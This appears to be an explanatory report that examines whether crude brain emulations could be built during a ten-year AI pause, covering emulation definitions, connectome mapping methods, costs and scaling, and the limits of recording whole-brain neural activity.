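# Could Crude Brain Emulations Be Built Within a Decade-Long AI Pause?

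## What is a crude brain emulation, and why might one matter during an AI pause?

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces how a brain works as well as its outputs. Researchers have tried to emulate small animals, but nobody has yet convincingly emulated even a roundworm with about 300 nerve cells. A crude emulation leaves out much of the brain's detail. Some people who worry about advanced AI hope that, if the world stopped building more capable AI for about ten years, even crude emulations of human researchers could help make AI safe before development resumed.

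### Neurons, wiring and the three tasks

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its signals. A neuron adds up the signals arriving from other neurons, and when the total passes a threshold it fires a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second. The spike travels along the neuron's output fibre to its synapses, the junctions where the neuron releases chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) puts the number of synapses in a human brain at 170 trillion. A connectome is a complete map of the connections between neurons, down to single synapses.

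Synapses change with experience, which neuroscientists call plasticity. Some changes last only seconds. Others strengthen or weaken a synapse over minutes to hours, and over days to weeks neurons grow new synapses and lose old ones. Learning and lasting memory depend on the slower changes.

Building an emulation takes three kinds of work. Researchers record the activity of neurons in a living animal, with electrodes or with microscopes that film cells engineered to glow when they fire. They also map the wiring, which destroys the brain. After the animal dies, they fix the tissue with chemicals, slice it, image the slices and trace each neuron from one image to the next. Then they write a computer model that connects digital neurons according to the map.

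*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) explains that the map alone is not enough. It shows which cells connect, but not how readily each cell fires or how strongly each synapse acts. Recordings from the living brain help modellers estimate those values. Modellers can also hold back some of the recorded activity and test whether the finished model predicts it. Without recordings, they have to infer the values from anatomy, and many different values will fit the same anatomy.

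### Emulation and simulation

Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the word "simulation" for a model that matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing what caused them. An emulation matches those outputs by reproducing their internal causes at a chosen level of detail.

Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It can imitate the diarist's style and opinions well enough to convince a reader. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up. A true emulation of the diarist would recall the memory, or report that there was none. A diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it, so a model can fit every page and still get that state wrong. This matters a great deal for research, because a researcher works largely on problems that nobody has written up yet.

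The distinction comes from Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. They also gave it a formal version. Take a system whose internal state x changes by a rule f in response to inputs I, and whose outputs O depend on the state through a function g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own state X, rule F and output function G, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It counts as an emulation only if F is the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

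No model could match a brain's behavior exactly. Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so tiny initial differences grow until the model and the original behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, under which the model's errors must stay smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulated person would only have to act as the original might well have acted on a given day.

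### How much detail counts as enough?

The phrase "at some chosen level of detail" covers a wide range of models. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on seven dimensions, including neuromodulation, in which chemicals such as dopamine alter how whole groups of neurons respond. They would call a model a simulation if it fell below a minimum standard, the "minimal brain emulation". *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web edition of their report (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), lists five requirements for meeting that standard. One is that the model use at least point neurons, simplified cells with no shape that add up their inputs and fire at a threshold.

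| Dimension | Least detail | Most detail | Required for a minimal emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Random or invented connections | Complete connectome with verified synapses | Accurate connectome at synapse level |
| Share of neurons | A small circuit | Roughly the whole body | Approximately all neurons in the brain |
| Cell types | One | Many, possibly including cells other than neurons | Some diversity |
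| Neuron model | Units that do not spike | Neurons divided into compartments | Point neurons or better |
| Timing | No concept of time | Microseconds or faster | Timescale of spikes |
| Plasticity | Fixed synapses | Growth and pruning of connections | None listed |
| Neuromodulation | None | Several interacting systems with feedback | None listed |

So a model could meet this minimum standard and still be unable to learn anything. Zanichelli and colleagues say that meeting the standard only makes a model a candidate. How faithfully it matches a real brain is measured separately.

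Schons led the same project, but in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* he sets a much stricter standard. He says a biologically faithful emulation needs full growth and pruning of connections, neurons modelled in several compartments, interacting neuromodulators and a virtual body. He describes even this as a lower bar for genuinely replicating a brain. No model of any animal meets this standard yet.

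Building to the lower standard assumes that the missing detail does not matter much. That is true if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that small-scale events affect the larger scale only in ways that a simpler description can capture. Computers have this property, so a programmer can emulate a chip by copying what it does with its bits and ignoring the currents in its transistors. Turbulent fluids lack it, so a model of one goes wrong unless it includes the fine motion too. Nobody knows at what scale, if any, the brain has scale separation. When Sandberg and Bostrom polled the experts at their 2007 workshop, most thought the necessary level of detail was somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track the concentrations of chemicals inside each part of a cell. Two thought that at least the first emulations might need to include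 the states and positions of protein complexes.

### Three kinds of crude emulation

A frozen emulation has real wiring and simplified neurons, but its synapses never change. It could answer a question using information already stored in its wiring, but it could not retain anything it worked out. The 2026 memo estimates that most demonstrations so far are of this kind, and that plausible behaviour might last for seconds or minutes. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), an online dialogue about an emulation plan by the researcher David Dalrymple, the organiser recalls Dalrymple comparing the result to patient H.M., who could no longer form new memories.

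A learning emulation adds plasticity, meaning that its synapses change with experience, following rules meant to match the brain's. Those rules are poorly understood, partly because the microscopes that can resolve synapses across a brain require dead tissue, so researchers cannot use them to track how the same synapses change over a week.

A brain-trained model uses little or no mapped wiring. Instead, its builders fit a machine-learning system to recordings of brain activity, or to behaviour, and let training find whatever internal structure reproduces the data. By the definitions above, this is closer to a simulation, even if it imitates brain signals as well as words. One participant in the 2023 dialogue thought that training on neural activity would be a little better than training on text, because neural activity carries more information about the process that produces the words. But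 they still saw a big possibility that the model would go wrong in situations unlike its training data.

Any of the three could be a copy of one person or a generic emulation built from data on many brains. Sandberg and Bostrom made a similar distinction in 2008. Their "species generic" emulation shows the full range of human behaviour and can learn as humans do, while their "individual" emulation also keeps most of the memories and skills of a particular brain.

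Whether an emulation could do research depends more on the combination of these choices than on either alone. A generic emulation would presumably have no training in mathematics or computer science, so it would have to study, which a frozen one cannot do. A model that is both generic and frozen might teach neuroscientists a lot, but it is hard to see how it would do research. The 2026 memo suggests that current roadmaps lead to such a model, and it interprets Schons's forecasts that way. Schons might object, since *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons's essay on what a human emulation would take, lists plasticity among the parts that any viable emulation must include.

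### The idea of emulated alignment researchers

Alignment work is research on making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. The worry is that AI may become more capable than people before anyone knows how to do this. Much of the discussion concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most of the mental work people do.

Emulated people look attractive here because they would start out human. An AI developer has to instil values through training, and current methods do this imperfectly. An accurate emulation of a decent and careful researcher would begin with that researcher's values and habits of thought, though a flawed one might not keep them. Because the emulation would be software, its operators could also run many copies of it, and with enough computing power each copy might think faster than a living person. Speed is the furthest of these advantages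 from present practice. Schons describes a 2024 model that had as many neurons as a human brain but was much simplified. It ran on 14,000 graphics processors at 1/120th of the brain's speed.

The introduction to the 2008 roadmap gives scientific, economic and philosophical motives for brain emulation, as well as the wish for backup copies of oneself. Safer AI was not among these original motives, though the roadmap mentions AI as a technology that might overtake emulation. The economic motive was that emulations could be copied. Shulman (2010) explored copying further in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganism*, arguing that groups of closely related copies might sacrifice themselves for one another, which could help solve global coordination problems but also put human values at risk.

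By then, people were already linking emulation to AI safety. Salamon's *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* reports an informal poll at a 2009 workshop in which the vast majority of participants thought emulation would make the arrival of AGI safer. Salamon argued that people already know a good deal about human psychology, so they could choose whom to emulate and design institutions around them. Many copies of fast emulations could then monitor later AI systems that were less like humans. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, she added that a world of emulations would not be a stable end state, and she presented emulation as a step towards safe AI rather than a substitute for it.

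Others were less sure. At a 2019 workshop of the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes emulation research, the main question was whether emulation would reduce the risk from AI or increase it. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) reports that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on catastrophic risks, doubted that emulation could help people keep up with AI, arguing that little could have helped horses compete with cars.

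By 2023 the proposal had become more specific. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* (2023) includes the idea of a team of uploaded humans working together on alignment. In May, Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) brought thirty researchers to Oxfordshire, with Sandberg as a chair, to ask whether a concerted effort could speed up emulation enough to matter. That November, the organiser of the dialogue on Dalrymple's plan described the appeal as "simply" running alignment researchers faster instead of making them more productive.

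### What a pause would change

Foresight Institute's first condition for the strategy was that AGI should not arrive very soon, which now looks hard to meet. The 2026 memo forecasts AGI within twenty years, and probably within five to ten. Schons thinks a human brain running on a computer is likely in the next few decades, but not in the next few years. In *How far are we from human brain simulation*, an article for the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research centre in Seattle, Muir (2026) similarly expects a simulation of a small animal's brain within several years and of a human's perhaps in our lifetime. Schons took up the subject mainly because he hoped it would reduce the dangers of AI, but the speed of AI development has made him less certain that it will.

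If these forecasts are right, emulated alignment researchers would arrive after the AI systems they were supposed to help align. According to the memo, even a superintelligent AI would probably need about a year to produce the first human emulation, because the brain tissue would still need chemical processing and imaging under microscopes.

A pause would change the order because neuroscientists could keep working while governments enforced a halt, or near halt, to more capable general AI for about ten years. The January 2023 workshop listed slower AI progress as one way to give brain technology time, while noting that it would need broad cooperation against strong financial incentives. Ten years is still short compared with "the next few decades". But Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so the current pace is a poor guide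 to what a large, well-funded effort could do.

The hope is realistic only if someone could build an emulated researcher in ten years and its work would be worth trusting. Leaving out plasticity, or the memories of any particular person, makes an emulation easier to finish in time, but it also removes some of the reasons to expect it to think like a good human researcher.

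## How fast can a brain's wiring be mapped?

Frozen and learning emulations both start from a connectome, and nobody has yet mapped any mammal's whole connectome. The largest finished maps are of fruit flies, which have fewer than 170,000 neurons. Mapping a whole mouse brain now looks feasible, because mapping has become much cheaper and new software may soon remove most of the hand correction that used to dominate the budget. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's. Imaging one with today's best electron microscopes would take about 190,000 scope-years (years of running one microscope).

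### From tissue to map

Researchers fix the brain by pumping preserving chemicals through it, then cut it into pieces. Zanichelli and colleagues report reliable results with pieces about 1 mm thick, but cutting smooth slabs gets harder as brains get bigger. For electron microscopy, a diamond knife then shaves the tissue into sections 30 to 100 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) thick.

The sections must be this thin because the wiring is so fine. The narrowest axons, the output fibres of neurons, are about 50 nanometres wide, and the gap across a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres. To trace the wiring, researchers need images with voxels (three-dimensional pixels) measuring 10 to 20 nanometres on each side. An ordinary light microscope blurs together anything less than about 250 nanometres apart. An electron microscope, which uses electrons instead of light, can show much smaller details.

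The software that traces neurons through the images sometimes splits one neuron into several pieces or merges pieces of different neurons. An axon one millimetre long crosses 50,000 images if they are 20 nanometres apart, so even a tiny error rate per image will break many axons. People find and correct these errors by hand, which is called proofreading. According to Schons, this takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that proofreading just the nearby axon branches of a mouse neuron of one difficult type takes about 40 hours, which costs about $400 at $10 an hour.

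### Faster imaging and tracing

The fastest electron microscopes split their beam into 91 beams that scan in parallel. They can record 3.6 billion voxels per second in bursts, but Zanichelli and colleagues put the effective rate at 100 to 200 million over months of operation, including stops to change samples and make repairs. An advanced instrument costs between $500,000 and $10 million, and only a handful of facilities worldwide own several fast ones. The greyscale images show the shapes of cells well but give little information about which proteins sit at each synapse, and those proteins affect the synapse's strength.

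Expansion microscopy enlarges brain tissue so that a light microscope can distinguish details that would otherwise be too close together. Researchers soak a piece of brain in chemicals that form a gel, anchor the tissue's molecules to it, and add water. The gel swells and pulls the molecules apart while roughly keeping their arrangement.

LICONN, a method that Tavakoli and colleagues published in 2025, expands tissue about 16-fold in each direction. Zanichelli and colleagues put its effective resolution at about 20 nanometres across and 50 in depth. Tavakoli's team imaged about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours with a standard light microscope. They traced the neurons with software built for electron microscopy and then proofread the result. The accuracy was comparable to that of the best electron microscope maps.

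LICONN can also label proteins in the same tissue. The team labelled proteins that distinguish excitatory synapses, which make the next neuron more likely to fire, from inhibitory ones, which make it less likely. They also labelled a protein found in gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between cells that electron microscope maps often miss. LICONN's main weakness is speed. It recorded about 17 million voxels per second, roughly a tenth of the effective rate of a 91-beam electron microscope.

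Protein barcodes make neurons easier to tell apart. E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, uses viruses to carry genes for 18 marker proteins into the brain. Each neuron makes its own random combination, which researchers reveal by staining the expanded tissue in several rounds. If a damaged section interrupts an axon, software can match the two ends by their barcodes. In a test on about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse hippocampus, a region important for memory, the method bridged gaps of a few tenths of a millimetre. It made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as tracing with a single colour.

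Barcodes would be much harder to use in a human brain. Eighteen proteins, each either present or absent, give only 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, combinations for 86 billion neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that even with 25 proteins, about 10 million human neurons would share both a barcode and a synapse with another neuron. Knowing where each neuron lies would resolve many of these cases. Getting the genes into the cells may be a bigger problem, because the virus the paper cites for delivery through the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20 percent of brain cells. Neurons also have to make the proteins while alive, so the genes would have to be delivered throughout a person's brain before death.

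Google's PATHFINDER aims to speed up proofreading with software alone, so it needs no genetic changes. It generates many ways of joining the traced fragments, and a neural network scores whether each result looks like a real neuron. Google's researchers trained that network on thousands of neurons that people had already checked. On high-quality electron microscope images, they reported an 84-fold increase in proofreading speed. Schons puts the resulting speed at about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue per hour. Zanichelli and colleagues caution that others still need to test it on different kinds of images.

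X-rays might eventually replace much of the slicing, since they can pass through tissue several millimetres thick. Researchers have used them to see individual synapses in specially prepared samples. But this imaging requires a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays, and time on these machines is scarce. Nobody has yet imaged large volumes this way at the resolution needed to see synapses.

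### Which brains have been mapped?

| Tissue | Neurons | State of the map |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, whole nervous system | About 300 | Complete in about ten datasets |
| Adult female fruit fly, brain | About 140,000 | Complete; published 2024 |
| Adult male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | 166,000 | Complete; published September 2026 |
| Larval zebrafish, whole brain | About 140,000 | Draft finished in 2026; proofreading continues |
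| Mouse cortex, 1 mm³ | About 120,000 | Traced by software; about 1,700 axons proofread by January 2025 |
| Human cortex, 1 mm³ | About 16,000 | Traced by software; 104 neurons proofread by September 2025 |

John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published the worm map in 1986, after tracing every neuron by hand and combining images from several worms. Nearly forty years passed before anyone finished mapping an adult fly's brain. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) reports that Davi Bock's laboratory took the 21 million images used for that map. Bock plans to spend the next part of his career on smaller projects for researchers who lack the equipment, rather than on another record-sized brain.

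The male fly map adds the nerve cord, which links the brain to the muscles. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls the map the largest brain map to date, and Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* reports that it contains 166,000 neurons. The record has grown only a little since 2024, when it was about 140,000 neurons.

The zebrafish is the most important recent addition because it is a vertebrate. *A connectomic resource for neural cataloguing and circuit dissection* (2025) described a dataset from a week-old fish that had more than 180,000 cell bodies and 30 million synapses but only some complete circuits. In 2026 a second project, Fish Fire&Wire, produced a draft map of a six-day-old fish. Researchers had recorded that fish's brain activity beforehand, so they can compare each neuron's activity with its connections.

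Google Research describes the draft as the first complete connectome of a vertebrate, but Janelia, the American research campus that helped to make it, says on its project page, *Fish Fire&Wire*, that the work is not yet complete. Other laboratories can request snapshots of the data if they agree not to submit papers using it before December 2027. Janelia expects the proofreading to take about 35 person-years. At 2,000 hours per person-year, that is about half an hour per neuron, similar to the figure for flies.

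The two mammal samples are at a much earlier stage. The MICrONS consortium collected more than a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of images from about 0.2 percent of a mouse brain. Software has detected 523 million synapses in that sample, but people have proofread only about 2 percent of its neurons. The human sample is less than a millionth of a brain. Both samples are useful for studying local circuits, but neither comes close to showing how a whole mammal brain is wired.

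The next step in mapping the mouse brain was supposed to come from BRAIN CONNECTS, a program the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) launched in 2023 with $150 million for 11 projects over five years. According to Schons, it aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and build the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. In one project, the Allen Institute plans to image up to 10 mm³ with two 91-beam microscopes. A Harvard-led team had $33 million to map 10 mm³ of hippocampus, but changes in NIH priorities in early 2025 seem to have affected its funding. As of September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues thought the technical work was continuing without NIH support.

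### Mapping a mouse for $100 million

Adjusted for inflation, the first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron. Recent maps of small animals cost about $100 per neuron, about a 165-fold drop in four decades. Mammal neurons are harder to map, and Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron for rodents. To map a whole brain for about $1 billion, the total cost would have to fall to $10 per neuron for a mouse and $0.01 for a human. The human target is one ten-thousandth of today's cost per neuron for a fly or fish.

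According to Schons, a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, found that mapping a whole mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost $200 million to $300 million for imaging and $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading. The imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Schons now argues that expansion microscopy, barcodes and PATHFINDER have made it possible to map the whole brain in about five years for $100 million.

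Most of the difference is proofreading, which made up more than 95 percent of Wellcome's budget. If PATHFINDER's 84-fold gain held across the whole brain, proofreading would cost between $83 million and $250 million. That would still use up most or all of Schons's $100 million, leaving little or nothing for microscopes. Schons's figure therefore depends on further gains in automation, or on barcodes that work across a whole mouse brain. Elsewhere in the same essay, Schons puts the cost of the first mouse map in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and later ones in the tens of millions.

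Five years of imaging looks more plausible. At the speed LICONN has reached, about 75 standard microscopes could image a mouse brain in that time, provided the chemistry worked as well on a whole brain as it did on the small sample. Nobody has run expansion, tracing and automated proofreading together at anything near that scale. A mouse connectome within a decade still seems realistic for a well-funded project, but $100 million seems an optimistic price for the first one.

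### Scaling up to a human brain

The estimate for a human brain starts from one for a mouse brain, which is about 500 mm³, or 500 million billion voxels at 10 nanometres per voxel. A microscope that records 200 million voxels per second would need 2.5 billion seconds, or about 80 years, to image them all. Zanichelli and colleagues express this as 20 machines working for four years. The figure is a projection from the speed of existing microscopes, since nobody has scanned a whole mouse brain this way.

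A human brain has a volume of about 1,200 cm³, or 1.2 million mm³. Dividing by 500 gives the factor of 2,400, so electron microscopy would need:

80 scope-years × 2,400 = 192,000 scope-years

This estimate is probably low, because it assumes 200 million voxels per second, the top of the effective range. At 100 million, the estimate doubles. Wellcome's plan for the mouse comes to 100 scope-years. Zanichelli and colleagues also say that imaging a mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 machines if progress matched the Allen Institute's current project. That is 200 to 250 scope-years for a mouse and about half a million scope-years for a human.

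For expansion microscopy, the starting point is LICONN's measured speed. A year has 8,760 hours, so a microscope that images 0.001 mm³ every 6.5 hours would cover about 1.35 mm³ in a year:

1,200,000 mm³ ÷ 1.35 mm³ per scope-year ≈ 900,000 scope-years

Faster light microscopes already exist. ExA-SPIM records 946 million voxels per second, about 56 times LICONN's rate, and has imaged whole mouse brains in 24 hours per colour. If it could image LICONN's tissue at that speed, the total for a human brain would fall to about 16,000 microscope-years. But its mouse scans were far too coarse to trace every neuron. A new lens, used with greater tissue expansion, should bring its resolution to between 50 and 150 nanometres, still coarser than LICONN's 20.

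| Method | Volume per scope-year | Mouse brain | Human brain | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91-beam electron microscope | 6.25 mm³ | 80 scope-years | 190,000 scope-years | Projected from existing microscopes |
| LICONN with a standard light microscope | 1.35 mm³ | 370 scope-years | 900,000 scope-years | Measured on 0.001 mm³ of tissue |
| LICONN with optics 56 times faster | 75 mm³ | 7 scope-years | 16,000 scope-years | Nobody has combined them |

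The faster combination may not work as well as calculated. A 16-fold expansion in each direction multiplies volume by about 4,100, so a human brain would become nearly 5,000 litres of gel. The expansion also dilutes the dye by the same factor, and a faster scan collects light from each point for less time, so the images might be too dim to trace. Extra colours would add to the scanning time unless the microscope could record several at once.

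Even so, the difference between these methods matters a great deal for a ten-year pause. To finish imaging in four years, researchers would need about 48,000 electron microscopes or 225,000 standard light microscopes. With the faster optics, they would need about 4,000, which a determined government could plausibly buy. One of the most useful things to find out early is therefore whether anyone can image fully expanded tissue at high speed.

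### What would a human map cost?

Cost estimates for the first human brain map run from a few billion dollars to about $100 billion. Each ExA-SPIM microscope costs between $175,000 and $250,000, so buying the 16,000 needed to finish in one year would cost between $2.8 billion and $4 billion. Spreading the scan over four years would require only 4,000 microscopes, at a cost of between $700 million and $1 billion. These microscope totals assume that the untested optics work. They exclude the cost of slicing, expanding and staining 1.2 million mm³ of tissue, storing the images and correcting the tracing.

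Schons estimates that the first map of a human brain would cost about $100 billion and each later one tens of billions, since the microscopes would already be paid for. He multiplies the cost of a mouse brain map by 1,000, keeps today's prices for microscopes and storage, and assumes that proofreading will be almost fully automated. In the same essay, he estimates that the first human emulation would cost tens of billions of dollars, which is less than his estimate for the map alone. The two estimates are consistent only if equipment becomes much cheaper first, and Schons says the emulation estimate could easily be ten times too low.

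Electron microscopy would probably cost more than either estimate. Multiplying Wellcome's imaging budget for the mouse by 2,400 gives between $480 billion and $720 billion. Mass production would lower that, but it seems unlikely to make electron microscopy as cheap as using a $250,000 light microscope.

Proofreading matters more than the choice of microscope. If the work grows in proportion to brain volume, Wellcome's mouse estimate implies a cost of $200–600 billion for a human, even after PATHFINDER's 84-fold improvement. Both the low estimate and Schons's therefore depend on software that corrects nearly all of its own mistakes. Such software seems likely to arrive before long, given how quickly AI has improved at other tasks. A pause would have to allow work on it to continue, which should be possible because tracing neurons does not require more capable general AI.

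None of these figures comes comfortably within the $1 billion target. At $0.01 per neuron, 86 billion neurons would cost $860 million. In the cheapest version of the plan, the 4,000 microscopes alone would cost roughly that much, and nobody has yet shown that they can do the job. A government that saw the project as essential to surviving advanced AI might well pay $100 billion. The practical limit would then be how fast factories and laboratories could expand.

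### Storing the images

An uncompressed scan of a mouse brain, at 10 nanometres and two bytes per voxel, would take up about one exabyte, or a billion gigabytes. The same scan of a human brain would take up 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of 16,000 exabytes for all the digital storage in the world in 2025, so one human scan would fill roughly an eighth to a sixth of it.

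Compression makes the data much more manageable. Li and colleagues showed in 2024 that electron microscope images can be compressed by up to 128 times without harming later tracing. At that level, images of a whole human brain would take up about 20 exabytes, before backups. Imaging the brain in a year would produce about 600 terabits of raw data per second, or about 5 after compression. Google has moved data at up to 13,000 terabits per second within its data centres. Storage would be expensive, but Zanichelli and colleagues do not expect it to stop a well-funded project. Recording 30 colours instead of one would multiply the amount of data by 30.

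### Only one chance per brain

Mapping a brain destroys it. Some electron microscopy methods scan the surface of a block of tissue, then shave or burn that layer away to reach the next. Expansion microscopy is less destructive because researchers can wash and stain the same gel several times, but they still have to cut up the brain and choose which proteins to label. If they later learn that they missed an important marker, they cannot recover it from tissue that has been destroyed.

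Software can fill some gaps. The LICONN team trained a model to predict the locations of certain synaptic proteins from the shape of the tissue alone, and it did well on images it had not seen. But such a model can only learn to predict proteins that somebody has labelled elsewhere, and only if they leave some trace in the tissue's structure. Keeping the raw images would also help, because researchers could go back and look for features they had ignored.

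A team building a generic emulation could make up for a missed marker by labeling it in another donor's brain, though this would take more time and money. If the team were copying a particular researcher, the missing information could be lost permanently. A careful team would therefore want to build a working mouse emulation using its chosen markers before it scanned anyone whose knowledge it hoped to keep.

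## How much of a living brain's activity can be recorded?

Nobody has recorded every neuron in any animal's brain at once. The best recordings cover about half of a roundworm's neurons, about 80 percent of a young zebrafish's brain and a little over 1 percent of a mouse's. Physical limits probably rule out a full recording of a human brain, so anyone emulating a person will have to infer most of what the neurons do from preserved tissue. There is some early evidence that this can work, but nobody has yet collected the data to test it properly.

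### What the wiring leaves open

A connectome gives the number of synapses between each pair of neurons. In a simple model, the input to neuron i is the sum, over every neuron j that connects to it, of three numbers multiplied together:

input to i = Σⱼ (sᵢⱼ × nᵢⱼ × rⱼ)

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from j to i, rⱼ is how fast j is firing, and sᵢⱼ is the strength of each synapse, which is negative if the synapse is inhibitory. The map supplies only n, so the modeller still has to find s and each neuron's threshold and response speed. *Connectomes*, a 2026 review, explains how simple spiking models fill in the missing values. Software predicts which chemical each neuron releases, modellers infer the sign from that, and they derive the strength from the synapse count by an assumed rule. Any mistakes in these steps carry over into the model's activity.

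These choices can change what a model appears to show. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, modelled the part of a fly's brain that learns about odours and compared its real wiring with a partly shuffled version. When Liu used the settings that best suited each wiring, the real wiring's memory for odours was more accurate by 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Liu allowed only settings consistent with recordings from real flies, the shuffled wiring was more accurate by the same margin. The result depended on the share of active cells that belonged to one subtype. Recordings suggest that this share is about 44 percent, and at that value the model with the real wiring failed to learn at all.

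Liu attributes the failure to the model, since real flies do learn. Without the recordings, the model would have looked like a success. Other results held up better. For example, a model of the circuit that tracks which way a fly is facing worked only with the real wiring, whichever tuning method was used. So wiring largely determines some functions, while others depend heavily on values missing from the wiring map.

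Recordings can supply those values and test the finished model, but passive recordings often fit several explanations. If two neurons fire together, one may be driving the other, or a third may be driving both. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend optogenetics, in which researchers engineer neurons so that light switches them on or off. Researchers can then activate one neuron and see which others respond.

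### Three ways to record neurons

Calcium imaging uses neurons engineered to make a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, which happens when the neuron fires. A microscope can film many such cells at once. But calcium levels change much more slowly than voltage, and most recordings take only 1 to 30 frames per second, so the recordings miss many individual spikes.

Voltage imaging uses proteins that respond directly to a neuron's voltage. It can detect single spikes and voltage changes too small to trigger one. Since 2008, the number of neurons it can record has grown from hundreds to tens of thousands, though recordings are still short.

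Electrode probes detect spikes directly, with timing accurate to about a millisecond. They record only neurons close to the probe, and it can be hard to tell which neuron produced which signal. Inserting a probe also damages tissue.

| Method | Most neurons at once | Speed | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calcium imaging | About 1 million, in mouse cortex | Usually 1–30 frames per second | Misses many individual spikes |
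| Voltage imaging | Tens of thousands, in larval zebrafish | Fast enough to see spikes | Short recordings |
| Electrode probes | A few thousand | About a millisecond | Sparse coverage and tissue damage |

None of these methods captures much of the brain's chemistry, because researchers have built sensors for only a small fraction of its hundreds of signalling chemicals. Most large recordings also require the animal's head to be held still, and they last minutes or hours. A model fitted to them is therefore based on only a narrow range of the animal's behaviour.

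### How far the recordings fall short

Zanichelli and colleagues define a whole-brain recording as one that captures more than 90 percent of the neurons individually and at the same time. By their count, no recording of any animal had met that standard as of September 2025. Schons reported much the same in 2026.

| Animal | Neurons | Best recording of single neurons | Data points per second at 200 samples per neuron |
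|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | About half when held still; under a third when moving | 60,000 |
| Larval zebrafish | About 140,000 | About 80 percent of the brain | 28 million |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 1 million | 14 billion |
| Human | 86 billion | Very small regions, in patients | 17.2 trillion |

Even a nervous system as small as the worm's can be hard to record. As the worm crawls, its head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and its body twists into shapes that no current software can track.

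The last column assumes 200 samples per second, a compromise that is too slow to time a spike precisely. The best imaging today records a million cells about 20 times per second, which gives 20 million data points per second. Recording a whole mouse brain at 200 samples per second would require 700 times as many, and a whole human brain 860,000 times as many.

Recording has improved quickly. In the 1980s, electrodes could sample about five cells 200 times per second, or 1,000 data points per second. Today's figure is 20 million, a 20,000-fold increase in four decades, or about twelvefold per decade. (Schons rounds today's figure down to about a million and gets a thousandfold increase.) At twelvefold per decade, another ten years would not be enough to record even a whole mouse brain.

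The pace may also slow, because the obstacles are partly physical. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Brain tissue scatters and absorbs light, so deep cells are hard to see. Stronger lasers would heat the tissue and damage the cells. Electrodes can reach deeper, but each needs wiring and has to stay in place. If one probe could record 1,000 neurons, a human brain would need 86 million probes. Imaging a person's neurons would also require delivering new genes throughout the brain, which is already a serious problem for the protein barcodes used in tracing.

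A complete recording may not be necessary. *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran, talk in the World Wide seminar archive, 2024) describes training a "student" network to reproduce the activity of a "teacher". The two networks had the same wiring but different neuron and synapse properties. The shared wiring was often not enough to make the student behave like the teacher. Adding recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons fixed this, and the theory can help researchers choose which neurons to record.

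That is encouraging for larger brains, where people can record only a small subset of neurons. But a human emulation would not have a perfect map of the original brain, as the student did of its teacher. Recording even 0.1 percent of a human brain would also mean recording 86 million neurons. And to copy a particular researcher, a team would have to record that person's brain while they were alive.

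### Forecasting a fish's brain activity

The larval zebrafish is the only vertebrate whose whole brain researchers can currently record at the level of single cells. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) uses a recording from one larva to test how well models can predict the brain's future activity. The researchers placed a six-day-old fish in a virtual reality setup, fixed its head, left its tail free, and filmed its brain for two hours. The fish saw nine kinds of visual scene, including moving patterns that it tried to swim against.

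The team identified 71,721 probable neurons, about half the number in Janelia's draft map of the same fish. They recorded one frame every 0.914 seconds, or about 78,000 data points per second. That is less than 0.3 percent of the 28 million in the table, even though this is one of the best recordings of any brain.

Models were given either the previous four frames or the previous 256 (nearly four minutes) and had to predict every neuron's activity over the next 32 frames (about 30 seconds). Lueckmann and colleagues scored each model by the average gap between predicted and recorded activity, and compared the models with two simple methods. One predicted that each neuron would continue at its recent average. The other predicted the neuron's average response to the same scene on earlier occasions.

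Most models beat the simple methods overall, but sometimes only slightly. With only four frames of history, fewer than half the runs (53 of 120) predicted activity 30 seconds ahead better than the average response to the scene did. A model that worked directly on the three-dimensional video did best with this short history. With the longer history, most models performed about equally well.

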